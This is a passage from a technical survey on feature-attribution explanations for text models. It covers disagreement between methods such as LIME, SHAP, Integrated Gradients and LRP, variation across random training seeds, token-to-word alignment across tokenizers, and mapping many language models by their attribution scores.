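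This could explain some of the earlier results. To judge whether two questions are duplicates, a model has to compare words across them, so interactions should matter more than in a film review. In the BiLSTM, tau between LIME and Integrated Gradients was much lower for Quora than for IMDb. Tying may raise agreement because it limits how much the words can mix. Neither study measured interactions, so both explanations are guesses.

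Treating "superb" and "wonderful" as one feature removes the disagreement, because every method then gives the pair a score of 1. However, the explanation no longer shows how the two words combine. If the whole text forms one group, the methods agree perfectly, but we learn nothing about the words. Laberge and Ahmad end their conference slides by asking how to interpret a group's contribution. They demonstrated grouping on tabular data and images, so its usefulness for text is still an open question.

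An alternative is to report interactions between words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a fact-checking model where the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. A score for the pair can show that the match between the two is what matters, which scores for single words can't do.

In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues earlier tried to reduce interactions by dividing the inputs into regions and explaining the model separately in each. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a second source of disagreement, dependence between features. In its toy example, one feature adds twice its value to the output and interacts with no other feature. Two methods still score it differently because it is correlated with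 another feature and only one of the methods takes the correlation into account.

How important a word seems can depend on what replaces it. If an analyst replaces "York" in "a flight to New York" with a placeholder, the model no longer receives the word. If the analyst instead uses a word that is likely to follow "New", the replacement will often be "York" again, and the word will seem unimportant.

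### Choosing methods for a comparison of models

A study that compares models should therefore use the same method and settings for all of them. Settings matter because two analysts can both use Shapley values and still treat an absent word differently. Keeping the method and settings the same removes the most obvious confusion, but the method may still be more accurate for one model than for another, as in the planted-token tests.

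Repeating the comparison with a second method that works differently from the first helps to detect this. If the first is Integrated Gradients, Grad-SHAP would be a poor second choice because the two share most of their computation. LIME or deletion would be a harder test. How well the two methods agree within each model is also worth reporting. There is less evidence for text generators, since most of the experiments above used classifiers. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* warns that noise can build up when a method explains one generated token after another.

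Researchers should then report the results for each method separately, because an average would hide a conflict between them. Suppose model A has a tau of 0.5 with model B and 0.3 with model C under LIME, and 0.2 and 0.1 respectively under Integrated Gradients. The similarity scores differ between methods, but B is closer to A than C is under both. If Integrated Gradients had instead given 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C, which model is closer to A would depend on the method.

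## The same model trained again with another random seed

Even with the same explanation method, two models may rank words differently just by chance. Training a neural network involves random choices, which depend on a starting number called the seed. When researchers fine-tune a pretrained model as a classifier, the seed usually determines the initial weights of the new layers, the order of the training examples, and which units are switched off at each step to reduce overfitting (a technique called dropout). Different seeds therefore produce different weights. If two copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds agree only moderately about which words matter, moderate agreement between BERT and RoBERTa isn't evidence that their rankings differ by more than chance.

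### Four classifiers, each trained twice

Zafar and colleagues tested this in 2021 on BERT, RoBERTa and their smaller distilled versions, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa. They used four datasets: financial headlines, SST-2 film-review sentences, IMDb reviews, and short biographies that the models had to sort into 28 professions. They trained each classifier twice with the same data and settings, changing only the random initial weights of the new layers above the pretrained encoder. They trained at most the last two layers of the encoder.

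The two copies gave the same label to 88% to 98% of the test texts, depending on the model and dataset. Zafar and colleagues compared explanations only for the texts that got the same label from both copies, because each explanation concerns the label the model predicted. They took the 25% of tokens with the highest scores in each copy and computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets. The table gives the average similarity over all 16 combinations of model and dataset. Random rankings would score about 14%.

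| Method | Two trained copies | A trained and an "untrained" copy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 65 | 29 |

Zafar and colleagues describe the values for two trained copies as far from the ideal of 100, but the disagreement seems smaller when counted in tokens. The top quarter of a 20-token sentence is five tokens, and two sets of five that share four have a Jaccard similarity of 4/6, or 67%. A typical pair of copies therefore disagreed about roughly one top token in five.

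Agreement on a single sentence can be much lower. For a review that calls a film "a deftly wrought suspense yarn", the two copies of BERT shared only "at" and "yarn" among their top six tokens, a similarity of 20%. For another review, they picked the same five tokens in a different order.

The averages also combine very different results from individual models. With Integrated Gradients, the two copies of DistilBERT had an average similarity of 74% over the four datasets, compared with 59% for DistilRoBERTa, 53% for BERT and 40% for RoBERTa. Comparisons involving RoBERTa will therefore tend to show low agreement whatever the other model is.

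### The copy that kept its training

Zafar and colleagues made the "untrained" copy by giving the top layers of the first trained classifier new random weights. They expected the first classifier's explanations to overlap much less with this copy's than with those of a second trained copy. With the plain gradient, however, the two similarities were within ten points of each other in 14 of the 16 cases. They concluded that the explanations of two equivalent models can overlap no more than those of a trained and an untrained model.

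But the "untrained" copy keeps its whole encoder, including everything the encoder learned in pretraining. It even shares any fine-tuned encoder layers with the first copy, whereas the second trained copy had fine-tuned its own. The gradient for the embedding $e_t$ of a token can be written as

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = J_t^{\top} v$$

where the matrix $J_t$ describes how the encoder's output changes when that embedding changes, and $v$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the encoder's output. New top layers change $v$ but leave $J_t$ alone. If the encoder reacts strongly to a token, the gradient will usually be long whatever $v$ is, and Zafar and colleagues ranked tokens by the length of the gradient.

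The result shows that gradient length depends mostly on the encoder and very little on what the top layers have learned. It doesn't show that explanations would stay the same if the entire network were random. Zafar and colleagues suggest randomizing the pretrained part as future work.

Kernel SHAP measures how the output changes when tokens are missing, so it depends much more on the top layers, and its similarity fell from 65 to 29. The average would be 25 without one outlier, RoBERTa on IMDb, where the trained and "untrained" copies had a similarity of 85. That "untrained" copy kept the same label until nearly all the tokens were removed.

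Zafar and colleagues were also surprised that explanations of the "untrained" copy beat random rankings in a deletion test. For BERT on SST-2, the copy's predicted label changed after they removed 26% of the tokens in SHAP's order, compared with 49% in random order. I don't think this counts against SHAP. A network with random top layers still computes its output from the text, and a faithful method should find the tokens that affect that output.

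### Two hundred copies of one classifier

Measuring how widely explanations vary between seeds takes more than two copies of a model. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model built like RoBERTa, with 200 different seeds. Each model learned to tell news from opinion using the same 8,000 articles by RTBF, the French-speaking Belgian public broadcaster. The seed controlled the initial weights of the top layers, the order of the articles and the dropout.

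Accuracy on 1,000 test articles ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. Less accurate models might have worse reasons for their predictions, so the researchers selected sets in which the best and worst models didn't differ significantly in accuracy. One set held the 100 most accurate models (95.4% to 96.6%), and another held the 100 models closest to each other in accuracy (95.0% to 95.7%). The researchers call such models equivalent but acknowledge that a larger test set would expose smaller differences.

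They explained the predictions with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and measured agreement on two news texts of about 50 tokens each. For each text, they split the explanations into two halves, joined each half into one list of scores, and computed Pearson's r between the two lists. They repeated this 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty, shown in brackets in the table.

| Models | Text 1 | Text 2 |
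|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.21) | 0.39 (0.34 to 0.45) |
| 100 closest in accuracy | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.38 (0.31 to 0.45) |
| 100 most accurate | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) | 0.42 (0.35 to 0.49) |

Selecting models by accuracy made almost no difference, so a few badly trained models can't be the cause. The choice of text mattered much more, and with only two texts we can't tell what value is typical.

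The study also shows heat maps from three seeds for a news report about a parliamentary motion. Two highlight mainly punctuation, quotation marks and conjunctions. The third highlights words such as "parties", "government" and "the European Union". All three models classified the article correctly. Someone who saw only one map might conclude that the classifier relies on style or on political content, depending on the seed.

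Bogaert and colleagues conclude that one model's explanation isn't enough and that researchers should describe the whole distribution of explanations across random seeds. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the proportion of adjectives. Its training always ends at the same solution, so its explanations never vary. However, its accuracy was only 88.9%.

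### How the text and the task affect agreement

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) studied when models trained with different seeds agree on which words are important, in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. For each setting they fine-tuned 200 models, using RoBERTa for English and CamemBERT for French. They kept a set of equally accurate models and again used LRP, explaining only texts for which all of these models predicted the same label.

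They correlate each model's scores with the average scores of all the other models, then average these correlations. This gives higher numbers than comparing models in pairs. Suppose each model's scores are a pattern common to all seeds plus its own random deviation, and the common pattern accounts for a share $\rho$ of the variance. Two models then correlate at $\rho$. But the average of many models has almost no random deviation left, so a single model correlates with it at about $\sqrt{\rho}$. A value of 0.7 on this measure therefore corresponds to only about 0.49 between two models.

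In the simplest task, every sentence had ten words. Sentences in one class contained the name "John", and those in the other had "James" in its place. All the selected models reached 100% accuracy, and their explanations agreed almost perfectly, with high scores only for the name. Shuffling the words of every sentence lowered agreement only slightly, but the difference was significant for all but one of the 80 texts tested.

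They then replaced "James" with random words, so that the second class was recognizable only by the absence of "John". LRP scores only words that are present, so it had nothing obvious to highlight in these sentences. Agreement fell to about 0.7, compared with about 0 for random explanations. Average scores were highest near the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. Models trained with different seeds can therefore produce quite similar explanations for a text that contains no word identifying its class, perhaps because they tend to give high scores to the same positions.

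The last experiment compared two realistic tasks. In one, the models sorted scientific abstracts into astrophysics and number theory with 99.8% accuracy. In the other, they sorted French articles into news and opinion with about 96% accuracy. Agreement differed significantly between the two tasks, and also between news and opinion articles. Loncour and colleagues suspect that vocabulary separates the two classes of abstracts more clearly, whereas the model has to relate words to each other to recognize opinion. The tasks also differed in language and text length, so this is only one possible explanation. The task had the largest effect on agreement, the class had a medium effect, and word order had the smallest.

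### Variation among models and among people

People who agree that a text is an opinion piece may also give different reasons. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, compared this variation with the variation among 100 CamemBERT models trained from different seeds. They asked 42 French speakers, 26 of them journalism students, to classify the openings of articles and highlight the words that led to their decision, using three colours to mark three levels of importance. The main comparison used ten texts, five from each class.

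People agreed more than the models about the single most important word, but the models agreed more when all the words were compared. People were slightly more consistent on opinion texts, while the models were clearly more consistent on news. On the measure Loncour and colleagues used, applied to all words, the models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion. These scores would correspond to a correlation between two individual models of about 0.36 to 0.64 for news and 0.16 to 0.25 for opinion.

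So it isn't possible to say in general whether people or models vary more. The format also affects the result, because people highlighted a few long passages and left most words blank, whereas LRP gave every word its own score. When the researchers sorted the LRP scores into four levels like the human ones, the models' agreement on the top word rose and their agreement on all words fell, bringing both closer to the human results. They caution that tied scores can raise a correlation without any deeper similarity. The choice of texts may also have made people look more consistent, since the ten texts came from a group of 16 that all 26 students had classified the same way.

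The people and the models also singled out different kinds of words. In one opinion text, people highlighted verbs such as "mock" and "worry", while the models gave the most importance to connectives such as "however" and "because". Both kinds of word may be real signs of opinion writing.

One of the ten texts shows why researchers compare explanations only where predictions match. All 42 people labeled it opinion, but 57 of the 100 models labeled it news. Models that predicted news gave high scores to the verb of a quoted sentence, while models that predicted opinion gave them to part of a phrase meaning "to be right to". The two groups had almost no top words in common. If the study had mixed the groups, disagreement about the label would have looked like disagreement about the reasons for it. Models with similar accuracy can still predict different labels. *Assessing the Macro and Micro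 Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two seeds of one model that are both 60% accurate but whose predictions overlap on only 20% of the examples.

### Evidence for a smaller effect

Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They fine-tuned BERT twice on each of four sentiment datasets, using different initializations, and computed Pearson's r between the two copies' importance scores.

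| Dataset | Gradient | Input times gradient | LRP | Attention tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, film-review sentences | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| SemEval, tweets | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| IMDb, film reviews | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Yelp, restaurant reviews | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

They write that initialization affects the scores only to a limited extent, and more for long texts than for short ones.

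This result may conflict less with that of Zafar and colleagues than it seems to, because the two studies used different measures. If the scores of two models follow a joint normal distribution with an r of 0.91, their top quarters have a Jaccard similarity of about 64%. For the plain gradient, Zafar and colleagues measured 63% between two copies of BERT on SST-2, which consists of the same kind of film-review sentences as SST-5. For IMDb, an r of 0.81 converts to about 52%, and they measured 72%. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that the two studies found similar amounts of agreement. They judged it by different standards, since one team compared it with perfect agreement and the other was concerned that the scores might be arbitrary.

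The much lower correlations for French articles are harder to reconcile with these results. Bogaert and colleagues got 0.13 to 0.42 for those articles, while Wu and Ong, who also used LRP, got 0.79 to 0.89. The two teams used different versions of LRP, and a restaurant review is more likely than a news report to contain a word that reveals its class. Loncour and colleagues found that the task had the largest effect, so I suspect it explains much of the gap. The method of computing r could also contribute. If Wu and Ong pooled the tokens of many texts, differences between the texts would have raised their correlations.

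Their results also show that consistent scores can be unfaithful. Scores from attention tracing, a method closely related to attention rollout, had correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 between copies. But when they deleted words in the order given by these scores, accuracy fell hardly faster than when they deleted words at random.

### Why retrained models disagree

One possible cause is redundancy in the text. When several words indicate the same label, like "superb" and "wonderful" in the toy models, the training data don't determine which of them the model should use, so the choice may depend on the seed. Zafar and colleagues suggest this explanation for their own results.

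A neural network can reach nearly the same accuracy with many different sets of weights. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) supports this account. In that study, SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave very inconsistent explanations for deep networks after any change to the random parts of training, but highly consistent ones for support vector machines, an older type of classifier.

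Models that differ only in their random seed can differ in their behaviour as well as in their explanations. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) describes groups of models that usually differed only in their initial weights and had nearly identical test results. On stress tests, which change the input in specific ways, their results varied much more, sometimes by a factor of ten. For example, the seed affected how sensitive language models were to information about gender. So when two seeds give different importance scores, both sets of scores may be correct.

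Some sources of randomness in training may also affect agreement more than others. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks for each setting, varying the initial weights, the data order or the dropout one at a time. They compared the top features of networks that predicted the same class. Changing the initial weights generally lowered the overlap most on tabular data, while the effects of the three sources differed less on images. They didn't test text, and the results could differ for a fine-tuned language model because most of its initial weights come from pretraining.

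The explanation method may itself be unstable. Kernel SHAP examines a random sample of word subsets, so two runs on the same model can give different scores. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of this sampling from that of retraining by using one seed for training and another for the explanation. In one example, two SHAP runs on the same credit model gave entirely different top-three features for the same loan refusal. On tabular data, retraining generally caused more disagreement than SHAP's sampling for small datasets and less for large ones. Sampling could also have caused part of the disagreement that Zafar and colleagues found with Kernel SHAP. Plain gradients and LRP always give the same scores for the same model and text.

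When feature attributions differ between seeds, researchers disagree about whether the difference comes from the models or the attribution methods. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) assumes that accurate models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network use comparable features. A reliable method should then highlight the same features in all of them, so disagreement between seeds counts against the method. If the models actually use different features, this test would reject a method that correctly identifies them.

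In the "John" and "James" experiment, where only one word could decide the label, LRP's results agreed almost perfectly across seeds, so LRP doesn't always produce disagreement between retrained models. This makes it more plausible that the models themselves differ on harder tasks, but it isn't proof, since LRP could be accurate for a one-word rule and inaccurate when a model combines many words.

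Kamp and colleagues found a similar mix of disagreement and regularity in their models trained on random punctuation. Models trained with the ten different seeds could rank different tokens highest, but when the researchers compared the models' rankings with ten sets of random rankings, they found that noise alone didn't explain the pattern.

Developers can also make training less dependent on the seed. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, found that in older convolutional and recurrent networks, an average of 40% to 60% of the most important units in the explanations differed between seeds. They then kept a running average of the weights during training and replaced the model's weights with this average after each pass through the data. This made the explanations more similar across seeds, whether they came from attention, gradients or LIME. Accuracy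 usually stayed about the same, though for one network it fell from 87.4% to 85.9% on the diabetes records that Jain and Wallace also used. Because the method changes the models, it doesn't show whether the original models' explanations were correct.

### Using seed agreement as a reference level

To show that two models rely on different words, we need to compare their agreement with the agreement between copies of the same model trained with different seeds. Suppose a firm wants to replace classifier A with classifier B. It uses the same method to score how important each word is to each classifier, and on texts where they predict the same label, the two sets of scores have an average Pearson's r of 0.40. To judge whether this is low, the firm retrains each classifier with several new seeds and measures how well the copies of A agree with each other ($r_{AA}$) and how well the copies of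 B do ($r_{BB}$).

If A and B had the same underlying pattern of importance and differed only through random deviations like those between seeds, their expected correlation would be

$$r_{\text{expected}} = \sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}$$

The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Copies of A | Copies of B | Expected between A and B | Observed between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
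| Second outcome | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

In the first outcome, A and B agree about as well as retrained copies of each model agree with each other. The firm then has no evidence that the difference in model type makes B rely on different words. The individual models still differ, and B may fail on reviews that A gets right, but retraining A would carry a similar risk. In the second outcome, A and B agree less than differences between seeds can explain. Either the two kinds of model have different patterns of importance, or the explanation method works differently on them.

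The formula applies to Pearson's r. With Kendall's tau or Jaccard similarity, it's simpler to report all three averages and check whether the agreement between A and B is lower than the agreement within each.

The firm also needs enough seeds. Five copies of each classifier give ten pairs within A, ten within B and 25 between them. These pairs aren't independent, because each copy appears in several of them. One solution is to divide the ten models into two groups of five in each of the 126 possible ways, and compute the gap between within-group and between-group agreement each time. If the real division into A and B has the largest gap, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/126, or 0.8%. With three copies of each there are only ten divisions, so the probability can't be lower than 10%.

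The reference level has to come from the same texts, explanation method and agreement measure as the comparison. The level can differ considerably between news and opinion, so an average over both may hide a difference in one of them. The retraining should also vary every source of randomness that matters to the claim. Models that share a frozen encoder and differ only in their retrained top layers will usually agree more than fully fine-tuned models, so using them as the reference could make an ordinary difference between A and B look large. Claims about differences in pretraining need models with different pretraining seeds, which the later comparison of 67 models includes.

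Removing the randomness from training would make the reference too strict. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared SHAP rankings on 24 tabular datasets and found much better agreement within one kind of model, such as decision trees, than between trees and linear models. In one experiment without variation in training, models of the same kind had a Spearman's rho of exactly 1. If that were the reference, any difference between two neural networks would count as evidence, even one that a new seed could produce.

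Retraining the largest language models from scratch costs too much, and developers rarely release several copies. Comparing two versions of the same model can serve as a rough substitute. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) deleted sentences from prompts and measured how the answers of 11 models changed. The squared correlation of these changes was 0.83 between Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, compared with a median of 0.45 over all pairs of models. These two versions differ in more than their seed, so copies that differed only in seed might agree more closely.

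## Models with different architectures and tokenizers

Copies of one model trained with different seeds all split a text into the same tokens, so their scores line up. Models from different developers usually have different tokenizers, so researchers have to convert both sets of scores to the same units before comparing the rankings, and the conversion itself can change a word's rank.

### One word, three pieces

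Suppose models A and B process the review "Superb cast, unforgettable film". "Unforgettable" is one token for A but three for B ("un", "forget" and "table"), with importance scores of 0.20, 0.14 and 0.08. The other words are single tokens in both models. The table shows three ways of combining the scores of B's pieces, with Kendall's tau between each resulting word ranking and A's.

| | Superb | cast | unforgettable | film | Rank of "unforgettable" | Tau with A |
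|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 1 | |
| Model B, sum | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B, maximum | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Model B, average | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.33 |

Researchers use all three rules. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) sums SHAP values, *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles* (2022) averages Integrated Gradients scores, and *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) takes the maximum.

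Adding up a word's token scores suits methods that divide a fixed total among tokens, such as Shapley values, because it preserves the total, which is the reason Ghosh gives for adding. Gradient norms don't divide a fixed total, so the case for adding them is weaker. Suppose every token's score were a random number between 0 and 1. A one-token word would score 0.5 on average. A three-token word would average 1.5 with the sum, 0.75 with the maximum and 0.5 with the average. The sum and the maximum therefore tend to give rare words higher scores, even when the scores are random, because tokenizers tend to split rare words. The average avoids this problem but lowers a word's score if only one of its tokens is important.

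Even with Shapley values, adding up token scores to get word scores doesn't fully remove the tokenizer's influence. If models A and B both classify a review as positive only when it contains "superb" and the whole of "unforgettable", removing any word has the same effect on both models. A treats each of the two words as one token, so each gets ½. B splits "unforgettable" into three tokens. The positive classification requires all four tokens, so each gets ¼, which gives "unforgettable" ¾ and "superb" ¼. The models' word scores differ only because B splits one of the words.

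Removing whole words solves this. If the analyst treats B's three pieces as one player, both words get ½ again. For speech models, *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* found that altering whole words gave much more consistent results than adding up finer-grained scores. LIME, SHAP and deletion can all operate on whole words. Attention and gradients still produce one score per token, so the analyst needs a rule for combining those scores.

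The rule for combining token scores may matter less for longer stretches of text. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) scored each worked example in a prompt and found the same overall trend whether it summed the token scores or took the maximum. Ranking single words is a harder test because words with neighbouring ranks often have nearly equal scores.

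### Two ways to align tokens with words

Sometimes a token also crosses a word boundary. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, faced this when they compared BERT with models whose input came from spaCy, a library that splits text into words and punctuation marks. They first record which characters each BERT token and each spaCy word covers, without counting spaces. For each word they then find the tokens that overlap it and add up the tokens' scores. If only part of a token lies inside the word, they count that proportion of its score. With $a_t$ for the score of token $t$, the word's score is

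$$a_w = \sum_t \frac{\text{characters of } t \text{ inside } w}{\text{characters of } t}\;a_t$$

In their example, a word covers characters 2 to 5, and two tokens cover characters 2 to 3 and 4 to 6. The word gets all of the first token's score and two thirds of the second's. If the tokens score 0.2 and 0.3, the word gets 0.4, and the remaining 0.1 goes to the next word.

ABLE, a 2026 method by Wang and colleagues, converts token scores into word scores by first assigning a score to each character. It divides each token's score equally among the characters the token covers, including spaces. It then splits the text into words at the spaces and adds up the character scores within each word. Each space's score goes to the word before it.

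When a token lies entirely inside one word, both procedures give its full score to that word, so a word made up of such tokens gets the sum of their scores. The procedures differ mainly in how they handle spaces and punctuation. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) instead skips words and gives every character a full copy of its token's value.

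### Spaces, punctuation and special tokens

Many generative models' tokenizers attach each space to the word that follows it, so the tokens are " a" and " superb" instead of "a" and "superb". Under ABLE's rule, part of each word's score moves to the previous word. Suppose " a" scores 0.02 and " superb" scores 0.35. The token " superb" has seven characters, so its space carries 0.05, which goes to "a". The word "a" keeps 0.01 of its own score and ends up with 0.06, three times its original score. This wouldn't happen with a tokenizer that leaves spaces out of its tokens, so two models could differ slightly on every word just because their tokenizers handle spaces differently.

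*Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) describes a related error in word probabilities. After "I was a mat", a model may give a high probability to "ron", which would complete "matron". If the text continues with " in" instead, that token gets a low probability, although the surprising word was "mat". This happens because the space that ends "mat" is part of the next token, so some of the improbability of "mat" is counted toward the next word.

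Whether punctuation gets its own score depends on how the text is split into words. spaCy treats the comma in "cast, unforgettable" as a separate unit. ABLE splits only at spaces, so it assigns the comma's score to "cast". In one restaurant review that Lai and colleagues show, the full stop is among the ten units with the most BERT attention. Splitting at spaces would have assigned that score to the last word of each sentence.

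Some researchers leave out punctuation, as Admoni and colleagues do to reduce noise. This is reasonable if the question is about words, but an exclamation mark can be real evidence in a film review.

Special tokens can take an even larger share. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to a chat model answering 120 short questions. The tokens of the chat template, which mark where each part of a conversation starts and ends, received 36% of the total absolute score, while the question received only 25%. Much of the template's share fell on the start token. The rest of the total went to the model's answer and the system prompt, the standing instructions at the beginning. Chat models from different developers use different templates, so a large part of one model's scores may fall on tokens that the other model never receives.

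Kamp and colleagues compute the scores with the special tokens in place and drop those tokens afterwards, because removing them first would change the model's input. Dropping them doesn't change the ranking of the remaining words, but a study should report how much of the total score was discarded.

### Four kinds of classifier

Lai and colleagues describe their study as the first systematic characterization of importance scores from different approaches. They compared two linear support vector machines (SVMs), XGBoost, an LSTM with attention and BERT. A linear SVM gives every word a fixed coefficient and adds up the coefficients of the words in the text. XGBoost combines many decision trees. The SVMs and XGBoost treat a text as an unordered list of words, while the LSTM and BERT can also use word order.

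The models classified 12,000 Yelp reviews and the film-review sentences of SST as positive or negative. In a third task, they separated genuine TripAdvisor reviews from fake ones written by crowd workers, in a set of 1,200 reviews. BERT was the most accurate on all three tasks (91% to 96%), and XGBoost was the least accurate (76% to 89%).

Each model has a "built-in" importance score. For the SVM it is the absolute value of the word's coefficient, for XGBoost it is the average improvement in training from splitting on the word, and for the LSTM and BERT it is attention. Lai and colleagues also explained every model with two post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP. They took the top words by absolute score, up to ten per text or five for SST, and measured the Jaccard similarity between the resulting sets. They used random sets of words as a baseline.

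The restaurant review, which praises a place for its burritos, illustrates the results. It has about 55 different words, so two random sets of ten would share 1.8 words on average. Counting the shared words in the lists that the paper prints gives:

| Models compared | Shared among top ten, built-in | Shared among top ten, LIME |
|---|---|---|
| SVM and XGBoost | 6 | 7 |
| SVM and LSTM | 5 | 6 |
| XGBoost and LSTM | 4 | 5 |
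| SVM and BERT | 1 | 3 |
| XGBoost and BERT | 1 | 4 |
| LSTM and BERT | 5 | 4 |

On average over the test texts, the SVM and XGBoost also resembled each other more than either resembled the neural models, whichever method produced the scores. With built-in scores on SST, XGBoost and the LSTM shared fewer top words than random sets would when k was 1 or 2. Other pairs were usually well above chance.

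The built-in scores are a poor basis for comparing models because the scoring method changes with the model. A word's SVM coefficient is the same in every review, while its attention score depends on the text. The choice of layer also matters, since BERT's final-layer attention resembled the SVM's scores more than its first-layer attention did. The LIME and SHAP results are better evidence that SVMs and XGBoost really are more alike, because each of those comparisons uses the same method for both models.

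On SST, similarity between models mostly rose as k increased, and the other two tasks showed no consistent decline. These results contradicted Lai and colleagues' expectation that models would agree most about the very top words.

Similarity tended to be lower in longer texts, and this relationship became stronger at larger k. Chance overlap could explain much of both patterns, because it is lower in longer texts and matters more at larger k. To find out whether models really diverge on long texts, the analyst would have to subtract the chance level for each text's length.

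### Same label, different words

On SST, Lai and colleagues generally found that two models share more important words when they predict the same label. They did not find this for Yelp with LIME, or for the fake reviews with any method.

Two models can rank the same words highest and still predict opposite labels. They ranked words by absolute score, and in a task with two labels, a word that counts for one label counts against the other. Suppose two models both rank "slow" and "moving" highest in a mixed review. If one gives slightly more weight to "slow" and the other to "moving", the first predicts a negative label and the second a positive one. Models can also predict the same label from different words, like the toy models, where one relies on "superb" and the other on "wonderful".

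The groups of texts on which the models disagreed were also small. The fake-review test set had 240 texts, and the SVM and the LSTM together made about 60 errors, so they disagreed on at most about 60 texts.

Ghosh similarly found that two transformer classifiers that detect biased language in news gave high scores to some of the same words, such as "dubious" and "antisemitic", but differed in their errors. On the same test set, one wrongly flagged 37 neutral sentences as biased and the other only 12, so their shared top words would be little help in choosing between them.

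### Do post-hoc methods reveal similarity or create it?

LIME, and to a lesser extent SHAP, generally made the models look more alike than their built-in scores did. Lai and colleagues suggest this is because LIME depends only on a model's predictions, not on its internal workings. If so, LIME could be revealing a similarity that the built-in scores don't show. An SVM and an LSTM whose predictions change in the same way when words are removed should get the same explanation, even though the SVM's built-in scores are coefficients and the LSTM's are attention weights.

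But LIME also fits the same kind of linear formula to every model, and that formula can't represent word order or interactions between words, which an LSTM can use but a linear SVM can't. In "not good", for example, an LSTM's output may depend on the combination, while an SVM adds two separate coefficients. LIME reports one number per word in both cases, so some of the difference between the models disappears. The researchers write in an appendix that post-hoc methods "smooth" the distance between models.

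The restaurant review gives a reason to suspect smoothing. LIME puts "and" in the top ten words for all four models, but only XGBoost's built-in scores do. If "and" is excluded, the SVM, XGBoost and the LSTM share the same number of top-ten words under LIME as under their built-in scores. The word occurs three times in the review, and LIME's standard text explainer deletes all occurrences together, so removing it may change every model's prediction more than removing a word that occurs once.

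The averages show the same pattern as this single review. With post-hoc methods, the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech among the top words was generally closer to the mix in the whole text. Words picked at random would also tend to match that mix, so some of the extra similarity may come from common words that LIME and SHAP select for every model.

Planted tokens could help settle whether LIME creates the similarity it reports between models. Researchers could train an SVM and an LSTM to rely on different invented tokens, put both tokens into each test text, and check whether LIME ranks highly only the token each model relies on. If it ranked both tokens highly for both models, it would be creating similarity. If it ranked only the correct token highly for each model, the similarity it reports on ordinary reviews would be easier to believe.

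### Mapping 239 language models

Wang and colleagues used aligned scores to compare whole models instead of single explanations. They collected 239 generative models from 24 families, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Pythia. The models have publicly available weights, date from 2022 to 2025, and range from 70 million to 72 billion parameters.

The texts were 1,200 English multiple-choice questions, 200 from each of six benchmarks on science, general knowledge and common sense. Each word in a question received one score per answer option, computed as input times gradient, so a question with 30 words and four options gave 120 scores. Joining the scores for all questions gave each model a list of roughly 100,000 numbers. A random projection, which multiplies the list by a matrix of random numbers, compressed it to 256 numbers while approximately preserving the distances between models.

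ABLE compares the signed scores, usually by cosine similarity, rather than ranking the words. Questions on which a model has large gradients therefore count for more, and a high similarity could come from a minority of the questions.

When the researchers drew the models as points on a map, those from the same family tended to group together, and fine-tuned models often lay near the model they came from. Some models were closer to others with the same specialty. For example, two mathematics models from different developers, Llemma-34B and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, were neighbours.

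Other patterns are harder to interpret. In a tree of ten model families, Qwen2 was near Llama, while Qwen3 was near the older Pythia and Bloom models. Wang and colleagues point to changes in Qwen3's training, which could explain why it moved away from Qwen2 but not why it ended up near Pythia and Bloom.

### How well the map holds up

The main test was whether ABLE can be used to detect a documented relationship between two models, such as one being fine-tuned from the other. The researchers collected 45 related pairs and 90 pairs with no known relationship, trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The table compares ABLE with other sources of information. AUC is the probability that a related pair gets a higher score than an unrelated one.

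| What the method compares | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Word-importance scores (ABLE) | 0.867 | 0.906 |
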